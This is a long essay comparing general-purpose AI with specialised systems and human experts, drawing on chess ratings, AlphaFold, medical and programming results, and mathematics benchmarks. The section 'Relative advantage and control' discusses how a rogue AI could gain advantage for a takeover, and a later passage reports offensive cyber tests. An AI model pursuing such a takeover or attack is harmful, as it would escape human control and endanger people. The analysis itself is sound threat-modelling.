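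## General systems against specialised systems

The claim about all agents compares a general-purpose AI with specialised machines such as Stockfish and AlphaFold as well as with people, and the machines are harder to beat. The main argument that a specialised machine will stay ahead in its own field is that a general system has to divide limited resources among many fields. This argument is weaker the more that training in one field helps in the others.

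### Triathletes and confederations

titotal observes that the winners of Olympic triathlons tend not to be champions at swimming, cycling or running alone. Triathletes have to split their training three ways, and the best body for a swimmer is not the best for a runner. In a relay, a team of the world's best swimmer, cyclist and runner would easily beat the best triathlete. titotal expects AI to develop similarly, with the winning designs being confederations of specialised AIs under a manager AI. The manager might not be very clever, just as the manager of a team of scientists doesn't have to be a better scientist than they are.

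The relay isn't quite a fair contest, because the team has three bodies and three careers' worth of training. It would be fair if the general system had three times the resources, which a developer can provide but a triathlete's coach can't. The conflict between body shapes is harder to overcome, and its counterpart in AI is the interference between skills that Millidge describes.

Most work also lacks the clean handovers of a relay. A commenter on an older post about general intelligence gave the example of planning an expedition like Columbus's. One specialist could say how to charm the royal court and another how to inspect the ships, but somebody has to decide how much time to spend on each, and that takes some understanding of both.

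titotal's *How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs* (2023) explains why a chess engine is so much more efficient at chess than a chatbot. The engine's programmers build the rules into it, so it can't make an illegal move. They design it to search ahead through possible positions, and they tune it to win games. ChatGPT's training rewarded it for predicting words, and chess was a tiny part of its data.

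The same essay named other tasks on which modular systems were ahead. ChatGPT was so bad at arithmetic that connecting it to the calculation program Wolfram Alpha was an obvious improvement. In titotal's view, a single network trained to produce whole YouTube videos would have produced "garbled nonsense", while separate programs for the script, the voice and the pictures could already make them. General models have since reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad, and in 2025 Google released Veo 3, a single system that generates short video clips with matching speech. But in chess, another of titotal's examples, specialised engines are still far ahead of language models.

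The engineer Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposes a more ambitious version of the confederation, called comprehensive AI services. Drexler argued that AI could automate the tasks involved in developing AI, such as collecting data and testing designs, one by one. The result would be a large collection of services, each with a limited job, that could produce new services as needed. AI could then surpass the best specialists in every field without any single system doing so. titotal also thinks a manager AI might learn to build its own modules, which would make it much more like a general system that trains its own specialists.

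### Whether generality costs too much

Stuart Armstrong, who writes about the risks of AI, asked in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) whether general systems might be possible but a poor use of effort. He imagined an AI with three abilities (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100. Its power is the three scores multiplied together, so a serious weakness anywhere is costly. He then supposed that three designs take equal effort to build:

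| Scores | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

The most specialised design is the most powerful, even though the formula penalises specialisation. Armstrong also supposed that specialists might combine badly, so that combining a (100, 5, 5) system with a (5, 100, 5) system gives only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205. All these numbers are invented, so they show only that a specialised design could be the best one to build.

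Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, replied that if specialised minds took fewer resources, evolution should already have filled the world with them. Instead it produced humans, who could learn chemical engineering and programming, which no animal had evolved to do. Armstrong answered that a small amount of understanding and planning may explain humans' success, and that more generality wouldn't necessarily bring further gains. He also relied on the record of AI up to 2014, when researchers had made great progress on narrow problems and very little on general ones, but that evidence is now out of date.

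### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make the most complete recent case for specialisation in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Their co-authors include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who helped to develop modern neural networks. Their argument relies partly on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997.

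The theorem concerns algorithms that look for good solutions by trying them. Let f be a function that gives every possible solution a score, from a finite set of solutions and a finite set of scores. An algorithm a tries m different solutions and sees a list of scores, d. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over every possible function f. If we give all functions equal weight, every algorithm is equally likely to see any given list of scores, so no algorithm is better than any other on average. Wolpert had proved a similar result about prediction in 1996.

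For example, suppose a function gives 0 or 1 for each of three inputs, so there are eight possible functions. Two learners see the first two answers and have to predict the third. One guesses that it will be the same as the second answer, and the other guesses that it will be different. Whatever the first two answers are, two functions fit them, one ending in 0 and the other in 1. Each learner is therefore right for exactly four of the eight functions, and no other rule could do better.

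Nearly all possible functions have no pattern. For example, there are 2^1,048,576 functions that assign 0 or 1 to every string of 20 binary digits, but computer programs of 1,000 binary digits or fewer can describe fewer than 2^1,001 of them. Any problem a scientist or lawyer would recognise has some regularity, so it belongs to a tiny minority of functions. One method can be better than another on every problem in that minority.

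The theorem shows that a learner must make assumptions about its problems, and that those assumptions will be wrong for some possible problems. But it doesn't favour specialised systems as such, because AlphaFold's average performance over all functions is also no better than random guessing. Armstrong had already called such theorems uninteresting because nobody needs an AI that does well in every possible environment.

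Goldfeder and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each, so a system that concentrates on a few will do better at those. This rules out an AI that is good at everything. But people specialise in a finite number of fields, so whether one system could surpass the specialists in all of them depends on how much of the learning those fields have in common.

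Suppose that reaching the level of a specialised system in one field costs 1 unit of computation, and that a fraction c of this pays for things that every field needs, such as language and basic reasoning. A general system pays for the common part once, so matching n specialised systems costs

c + n(1 − c)

If 100 fields have nothing in common, a general system covering them all needs 100 times the computation of one specialised system. If 90% of the computation is common to every field, it needs 10.9 times as much, and if 99% is common, about twice as much. Leading general models get far more computation than almost any specialised system, so in many fields they could have enough even if they needed ten times as much. Nobody has measured c, the common share, across a wide range of professions, and it probably varies a great deal.

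Goldfeder and colleagues reply that skills can interfere with one another, which researchers call negative transfer. Developers of large models partly avoid it with a design called a mixture of experts, in which the model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Goldfeder and colleagues see this design as an admission that specialisation works better, because the model does best when different parts do different jobs. However, the parts needn't correspond to human professions. Google researchers examined one such model and found that some sub-networks handled things like punctuation.

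They conclude that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry will not fold proteins as well as a protein-folding specialist unless it "internally recovers specialization". This exception is important because a single general system with specialised parts could satisfy the claim about all agents. They also propose a goal called superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do. Anyone who thinks this goal is achievable accepts something close to the claim about humans.

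### LeCun and Hassabis

LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He gave the example of chess, which he thinks people are terrible at because they can't remember and compare enough possible lines of play.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns. But he argued that the architecture of a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximately systems of this kind. He also found it amazing that people invented chess, since their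 brains evolved for hunting and gathering.

Hassabis was mostly describing what a mind could learn with unlimited resources, while LeCun was describing what a mind does with the resources it has. Goldfeder and colleagues make this point in reply to Hassabis, adding that people, with finite memory and attention, can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis's concession matters more than the disagreement for the claim about all agents, because if every real system must specialise to some degree, a general system has to overcome whatever advantage a narrower one gets from specialising further.

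### The bitter lesson

Those who expect general systems to win often cite the computer scientist Richard Sutton. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that over 70 years of AI research, programs built on researchers' own knowledge of a field had repeatedly done better for a while, then been overtaken by general methods that used more computation. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

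DeepMind's game-playing programs followed the same path. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one method. Its successor MuZero matched it without being given the rules, as Sereda notes in *LLMs and path autonomy*. Although the method was general, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each finished player was a specialist.

The bitter lesson is about methods, though people often stretch it into a claim about systems. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson but still expect specialised systems to outperform general ones. They think developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, while the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

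A better argument for general systems is that knowledge from one field helps in others. In 2023 Bloomberg trained a language model called BloombergGPT on text that was about half financial. Later that year other researchers found that GPT-4, a larger general model, beat it at several financial tasks, though smaller models tuned for a single task did better than GPT-4 on some others. Reading a company's accounts apparently depends on general skill at language and arithmetic as well as having seen many accounts.

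A specialised system can also be made by giving a copy of a general model G extra training in field f. Unless that training is useless, the copy will be better at f than G is, so G can't be the best AI in that field. The claim about all agents could then hold only if G had already learned everything that the available training could teach in every field, or if we counted G and its copies as one system. This objection is harder to answer than the one from triathletes, because the specialised copy starts with everything G knows.

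### Chess engines and language models

Chess is the clearest case of a specialised system staying ahead. In March 2026 the Computer Chess Index (2026) rated Stockfish 18 between 3553 and 3665, depending on how much time the engines had. Stockfish's developers have since released version 19, which they say is up to 44 points stronger.

*LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a small independent site, gives the most recent chess ratings for language models, on the scale used by the chess website Lichess. In November 2026 its top language model was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2243. The site estimates that this equals about 2130 in ordinary human tournaments, the level of a strong club player. The rating is based on 13 games and has an uncertainty range of 2038 to 2449. GPT-6 Astra's rating of 1996 is better established, with 61 games. The site also includes a chess engine called eubos, which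 it rates at 2357, more than a thousand points below Stockfish. Eubos has won 63 of its 64 games there and drawn the other.

The human and engine rating scales are not really the same, but if we treat them as the same, Gemini 4 Carbon is nearly 1,500 points below Stockfish and should score about one point in every 5,000 games against it. Ratings from different groups of players can't be compared, according to *LLM Chess*, another leaderboard. The two lists that include Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview give it very different ratings. The Lichess-based site rates it 2178 in its best setting, while *ChessBench* (2026), a short paper credited to the chatbot Claude, rates it 1149. Still, no choice of scale would bring a language model near Stockfish.

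Language models also still attempt illegal moves, which Stockfish can't do. Gemini 4 Carbon's first attempt at a move is legal 99.8% of the time. If mistakes are independent, it would attempt at least one illegal move in about 8% of 40-move games. GPT-6 Astra's first attempt is legal 99.5% of the time, which raises the figure to about 18%.

Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* explains part of the difference. A chess engine calculates an enormous number of positions, while a language model relies on recognising patterns and considers few moves, as people do. Yet people still did better than the models on Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025). The two best of five human players found the right move in 75% of the puzzles they tried, while in December 2025 no leading model reached 40% on the full set. Epoch AI used the chess engine Stockfish to decide which moves were right.

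Chess skill in language models also doesn't follow general ability very closely. The Lichess-based site rates GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, at 1643, and GPT-4, a more capable model from the same year, at 6. A program that picks legal moves at random gets 400. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, gets 1587 in its best setting, slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Differences in training data probably explain much of this. No company has a strong reason to make its chatbot good at chess when Stockfish is free, so these ratings may show how far general systems lag when nobody tries to improve them, and little about what they could do if someone did. *ChessArena* (Liu, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. In its tests, none of the 13 language models could beat a program that imitates amateur players, but extra chess training brought a small model close to much larger reasoning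 models.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the example that Goldfeder and colleagues rely on most. Google DeepMind trained it to predict protein shapes, using the roughly 170,000 that scientists had already worked out. In a 2020 competition, it did far better than every other entry. A language model asked for a protein's shape would normally run AlphaFold or a similar program instead of working out the shape itself.

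AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, is some evidence in favour of more general systems. It predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and DeepMind reported that it was much more accurate than the specialised programs researchers had used for each of these tasks. The broader system probably did better because the same physics governs all these interactions. DeepMind had also removed some of the knowledge about protein geometry that it had built into the previous version, as Sutton would have predicted.

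AlphaFold 3 is still a specialised system by any ordinary standard, since it can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter. But it shows that the best scope for a system can be wider than existing specialities. Nobody knows whether the best scope for a biology system would include a field as distant as law.

### Programming and medicine

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) makes an unusually direct comparison between a specialised and a general model. OpenAI trained o1, a general reasoning model, further on programming and added a hand-designed procedure that generated many programs for each problem and chose which to submit. The resulting system, o1-ioi, competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, and scored 213 points, around the middle of the human contestants. OpenAI later gave the same problems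 to an early version of o3, a newer general model, without any hand-designed procedure for the contest. This model scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

On Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, o1 was rated 1673, its specialised version o1-ioi was rated 2214, and the newer general model o3 was rated 2724. Specialising o1 therefore gained about 540 points, while moving from o1 to o3 gained about 1,050. This fits the bitter lesson, but o3 was newer than o1-ioi and had more training. OpenAI didn't report what o3 would have scored with the same special preparation, which would probably have raised its rating. A company that wants the best contest programmer at a given moment should still specialise its best model, though the advantage may last only until the next model arrives.

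General and specialised models have overtaken one another on MedQA, a test of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination.

| Model | Date | Type | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2 (Google) | May 2023 | Tuned for medicine | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt (Microsoft) | November 2023 | General | 90.2% |
| Med-Gemini (Google) | April 2024 | Tuned for medicine | 91.1% |
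| o1-preview (OpenAI) | November 2024 | General | 96.0% |

Medprompt is a prompting method that shows the model solved examples similar to the question, has it write out its reasoning, and takes a vote among several answers generated with the options in different orders. Nothing in the method is specific to medicine. The o1-preview result didn't require Medprompt because o1-preview is a reasoning model.

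The table mixes different companies' models and different amounts of computation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of specialising. It is also uninformative once scores approach the maximum. Examination questions cover medical knowledge that is widely available online, which favours general models. Tests of reading an unusual scan or managing a patient over several months might give a different result. The sequence suggests that medical tuning improved scores by only as much as a few months of general progress, at least for this kind of question.

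### Whether the cyber and coding models are separate

Companies sometimes sell a version of a general model for a particular field. In September 2025, for instance, OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further for programming. It is only lightly specialised, since nearly all of its training was the same as GPT-5's, so its release does not show that specialised systems have won out over general ones.

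OpenAI's strongest cybersecurity system in 2026 is its general-purpose model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* claims that this one model leads in software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. OpenAI ran the security tests without the production safeguards that normally restrict what the model will do. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leader. On ExploitGym, a harder test, it scored 42.4%, against 30.3% for Sol.

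A less restricted version of such a model can therefore do more in one field without any special skill in it. A general assistant and a security tool may be the same model with two sets of rules. The figures are OpenAI's own and compare Astra with the company's earlier model, so they don't show that Astra beats security software from specialist firms. The safest conclusion is that at least one leading company did not need to build a specialist system to get a large improvement in a specialised field.

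### One system or two

titotal thinks a very powerful general AI might choose to answer every chess question by running the chess engine Stockfish, just as people use calculators for huge sums they could train themselves to do in their heads. Whether the AI would then be the best chess player depends on whether we count Stockfish as part of it.

One option is to count any tool the system can use as part of its ability. A general AI with access to Stockfish then plays chess as well as Stockfish does, but so does a person with a laptop or any other AI that can run it, so the general AI doesn't surpass them. We could weaken the claim to say that no other agent does better, but in chess that would be true of anyone who can download Stockfish, so the claim would be uninteresting.

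The other option is to count only what the system can do without outside programs. This gives a definite answer for chess, where language models lose badly, but it is a strange rule in most other fields, since we don't judge accountants without their spreadsheets. It is also hard to apply when the general system writes the program itself. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that with modern computers it is not particularly difficult to create a program that plays much better than Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the best human player ever. A general AI that is good at programming could presumably write one, and it would be odd to credit that program's skill to somebody else.

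A sensible compromise is to count tools that the system built or that its developer supplies with it, but not tools that everyone can get. A general AI with Stockfish attached would then get no credit for Stockfish's chess ability, while Drexler's collection of services would count as one system if a single company ran it. This would make the claim about all agents easier to satisfy, but the claim would be mostly about companies or platforms, not individual minds.

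### The cost of generality

A general system that matched every specialised one could still lose customers to them if it cost more to use. The Lichess-based site reports that Gemini 4 Carbon costs about 35 cents a game and that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview costs nearly four dollars in its best setting. Stockfish plays much better chess on an ordinary laptop for almost nothing.

The difference between language models is smaller but still large. In 2025 Google released MedGemma, a set of small models tuned for medicine. Google said that the 27-billion-parameter version scored 87.7% on MedQA, within three points of the much larger general model DeepSeek R1, and cost about a tenth as much to run. A hospital that asks the same sort of question a million times a day has good reason to prefer MedGemma, even though it scores slightly lower.

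The claim about all agents concerns the level of performance, so cost doesn't affect it, but cost does affect what the world will look like if the claim is true. Goldfeder and colleagues compare AI systems to species and companies, which disappear if they use too many resources for what they achieve. Cheap specialised systems could therefore do most of the world's AI work even if one expensive general system was better than all of them. Developers often train small models on a large model's answers, so the cheap specialists may depend on the expensive generalist for their skill.

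### Relative advantage and control

Grilo thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely because the AI would need an advantage over most other agents, including other AIs, to succeed. Since specialisation brings large gains, Grilo expects other systems to surpass that AI in most of the abilities that matter.

Many specialised systems are only tools, though the argument treats them all as opponents. Stockfish and AlphaFold have no goals of their own and work for whoever runs them. If an AI could use the best specialised programs, being worse than them would hardly hold it back, and its rivals would have an advantage only if they could deny it access. Wei Dai made a related point that a narrow tool becomes much more dangerous when a person with ordinary general abilities uses it.

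Armstrong's scoring system can show when specialised agents would be stronger than a general one. Suppose a general AI scores 90 in all three abilities, and three specialists each score 100 in one and 5 in the others. The general AI has a power of 729,000 and each specialist has 2,500. If the specialists cooperated perfectly, they would together score 100 in all three abilities, with a power of 1,000,000, and would beat the general AI. But if disagreements and delays reduced each of their combined scores by more than a tenth, the general AI would be stronger. Grilo's argument therefore depends on the specialists, or the people in charge of them, cooperating well, as well as on the specialists being better in their own fields.

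Copying makes the problem worse, because a developer could make a thousand copies of one general system and train some further in cybersecurity, others in engineering and others in persuasion. Each copy would be close to the best in its role, and together they would be a confederation in titotal's sense, made from one system. They might also cooperate more easily than rival companies' systems, since they would start with the same knowledge and probably similar aims, though further training could change those aims.

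Defenders could make copies too. titotal imagines a future in which every rogue AI meets a thousand equally powerful safe ones, so that progress in AI never gives a rogue system an advantage. If the defenders ran the same model as the attacker, they would probably share its weaknesses, and whatever turned one copy against people might affect the others. Defenders built by different developers would be less likely to fail together, but they could help only if their developers had kept up with the leading system.

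## Results against top specialists where answers can be checked

AI companies publish most of their records in fields where a computer or a referee can mark an answer right or wrong. These are the easiest fields in which to compare a machine with specialists, but a record there can mean less than it seems to. Four questions help in judging one:

1. Is the system general-purpose, or did its developers build or tune it for the task?
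2. Were the humans in the comparison among the best in the field?
3. Did both sides have the same time and tools?
4. Who measured the result?

### Mathematics problems with known answers

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Each has a definite answer that a program can check. The hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. The best score on it rose from about 5% to nearly 100% in 14 months.

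| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Problems in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% | 50 |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 48 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 48 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 43 (corrected) |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and a correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. If 42% of the old Tier 4 keys had been wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have been about two-thirds of the maximum. The real effect was probably smaller, since not every error makes the answer key wrong, but the jump to 97.6% overstates how much the models improved in those six months.

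All of these models are general-purpose. They could search the web and run code, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* defends because the problems aren't public and mathematicians look things up too. Epoch AI is independent of the AI companies in most respects, but OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the 48 older Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Cheating would produce the opposite pattern, but with so few problems the gap may be chance.

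The human baseline is the weak point of this comparison. In 2025, before Tier 4 existed, Epoch AI gave 23 FrontierMath problems to eight teams of mathematicians and strong students, who had four and a half hours and internet access. The average team solved 19%, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's small model o4-mini solved 22%. There seems to be no such trial for Tier 4, and one would be hard to run, because a specialist might need weeks for a problem in their own area and couldn't begin on most of the others. Each problem's author can certainly solve it. Astra therefore did alone what had previously taken dozens of specialists, which no human could match, but its score can't show that it is better on any single problem than the person who wrote it.

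Contests allow comparison with humans, but the competitors are not the top specialists in their fields. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's models reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems, but five school pupils solved all six. The OpenAI model had no tools and about as much time as the pupils, according to a post in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), though nobody outside the company knew how much computing it used. The olympiad's own markers graded Google's answers, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to grade its model's answers. The scores companies have announced for the 2026 olympiad are their own claims.

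First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, came closer to pitting a machine against specialists. Leading mathematicians set ten research problems that they had already solved, a couple of which had been open for years, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten, and its researchers sometimes prompted the model to clarify or refine an argument. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after experts had looked at the proofs, OpenAI thought at least five were likely correct and accepted that one it had been confident about was wrong. The model therefore solved perhaps half of the problems and the specialists all ten, but the specialists had chosen problems they could solve.

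### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved problems have the opposite bias. Every human scores zero on them by definition, so a single success puts the machine ahead.

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model produced the first AI result to impress mathematicians widely. It disproved a 1946 conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. Jacob Tsimerman, who has since won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, had tried to disprove the conjecture himself and failed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. On this problem, at least, the model did better than a top specialist who had made a serious attempt.

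To measure how often models fail as well as succeed, Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, to choose the most interesting and difficult of the 652 still open in August 2026. He chose 68. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave each of five general-purpose models one attempt at each of the 68. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. They had a library of mathematics papers but no internet, and each attempt stopped after 72 hours of working time or $300 of computing.

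GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes further attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five. Astra disproved one conjecture in all six attempts, proved another in all four, and solved each of two others in one of three attempts. Another 172 attempts, spread over most of the remaining problems, produced no solutions, and the whole effort cost more than $220,000. It seems that Astra could not solve most of these problems at any modest price.

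A better model solved many more of the problems than repeated attempts had. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many of these solutions came from one release by OpenAI.

The score on the Erdős set may understate what the models can find, because writing a proof in Lean is a heavy extra burden that human mathematicians rarely take on. The disproof of the unit-distance conjecture takes 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, but the Lean version runs to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it has to prove a deep theorem that the prose version cites. On the other hand, the set leaves out the 565 Erdős problems that already had solutions, most of them by people, so it can't show whether models or people are better at Erdős problems in general.

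### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, nearly all produced by an unreleased model. A spokesperson said almost every result came from one agent following one prompt, in some cases after several attempts, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of reasoning by the paid version of ChatGPT. Two manuscripts claim to settle the Haldane conjecture, which the physicist Hal Tasaki has worked on for nearly 40 years.

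OpenAI withdrew three of the preprints within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that the mistake was elementary, and that OpenAI also amended several other preprints whose errors had invalidated their results.

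About 42% of the main results come with Lean proofs. People have to check the rest by reading them, which is slow. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop. As of late November, nobody had checked one of the most prominent results, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist whose own work the result simplifies, told the Financial Times that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026).

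The number of correct proofs doesn't give a success rate. OpenAI says its model failed on thousands of other problems, but it hasn't published them, although Sutherland has asked it to. If it failed on 3,000 and all 372 results hold up, the model solved about 11% of the problems it tried. That would be astonishing for problems that specialists had left open, but some of the 372 results are only partial advances, and some of the questions may have had little attention. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because they are so specific. That would be impressive if the questions are good, but it would also mean that no specialist had tried to answer them.

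### The prize problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and people had solved only one before 2026. There are now claims that AI systems have solved three more, but these claims vary widely in how well they hold up against the four questions.

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. About 10,000 of its agents worked for 88 hours and showed that solutions can break down in finite time, in a version of the problem where an outside force acts on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on the problem for months, allege that OpenAI drew on their unpublished ideas, which OpenAI denies. If the mathematicians are right, the agents built on the specialists' progress. Experts had made a milder complaint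 about a batch of ten OpenAI results in August, telling Scientific American that two of the most exciting reused recent ideas without proper citation.

Checking the results has also been difficult. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match the argument in OpenAI's paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean version is a valid solution, so OpenAI's system may have produced two different proofs. For Yang–Mills, a problem from particle physics, OpenAI says its model has proved half of what the prize requires, but it is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examines it. Until others can read the proof, the claim can't be used as evidence.

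The best-verified result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November as a file of 17 million lines of Lean. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, ran it through several independent checking programs and certified it the next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland checked it separately and found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance.

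A specialist working with a general-purpose AI got the result that had eluded other specialists for 167 years, so it doesn't show AI surpassing them by itself. Alpöge had wanted to prove the hypothesis since his student days and knew the field deeply. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and that he isn't yet expert in the parts it contributed. He hasn't disclosed his prompts or the computing he used, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed, and nobody knows how far either would have got alone.

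### Programming and security

The International Collegiate Programming Contest gives teams of three university students five hours to solve 12 problems. At the 2025 world final, the best team solved 11. OpenAI's system solved all 12 under the same time limit, and the contest's judging software marked its submissions. GPT-5, a general-purpose model, solved 11 of them, and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. OpenAI says it did no special training for the contest. However, it could run as many copies in parallel as it liked, while each student team shared one computer.

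Students at a world final are superb programmers, but not necessarily the best alive. Two months earlier, the Japanese contest site AtCoder had invited a dozen of its top competitors to a ten-hour contest on optimisation problems, which have no perfect answer and reward steady improvement. OpenAI's entry finished second, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak.

Anthropic runs a test closer to paid work. It gives a model a program that trains a small language model and asks for a faster version of the program that does the same job. In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the program about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

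Mythos Preview is general-purpose, but the result is weaker on the other three questions. The human figure is for a skilled person, not one of the few top engineers who do this for a living. It also covers at most eight hours of work, and an expert given a week might find much more. Finally, the company measured its own product. The gap between 52 and 4 is so wide that Claude is almost certainly better than an ordinary good programmer with a day to spend, but any claim that it beats the best performance engineers would be a guess.

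Cybersecurity has a more independent measurement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. In April 2026 it reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, the true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

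The 20 hours is an estimate, not a specialist's measured time, so the model was not compared directly with a person. The network also had no defenders trying to stop the intruder, as a real one might. An expert who can finish the exercise in 20 hours would presumably finish it most of the time, while the model succeeded in only three of ten attempts. The specialist was probably still more reliable than the model, but probably slower and more expensive.

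### Humanity's Last Exam

All of these results come from mathematics and computing. Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released in early 2025, covers more than a hundred subjects, from classics to chemistry. Nearly a thousand specialists wrote its 2,500 questions. The best models at the time scored under 10%. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them.

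No human could come close to those scores, because nobody knows more than a few of the subjects, but a specialist might still beat the model in any one of them. A model that is strong in one subject also won't necessarily do well across the exam. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier but came last on Humanity's Last Exam in OpenAI's own comparison tables.

The answer key is also unreliable. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that published work contradicts about 29% of the answers in chemistry and biology. A later review for the exam's organisers put the figure nearer 18%. These rates are high partly because the organisers kept only questions that leading models got wrong. For example, if contributors send in 100 questions, five of them with wrong answers in the key, and the models can solve three-quarters of the other 95, the filter removes 71 sound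 questions and keeps 24. It also keeps all five faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions therefore rises from 5% of the submissions to 17% of the exam. If 18% of the whole exam were faulty, a perfect candidate would score about 82%, so a score of 57% would be closer to the maximum than it looks.

### Why a cheap check matters

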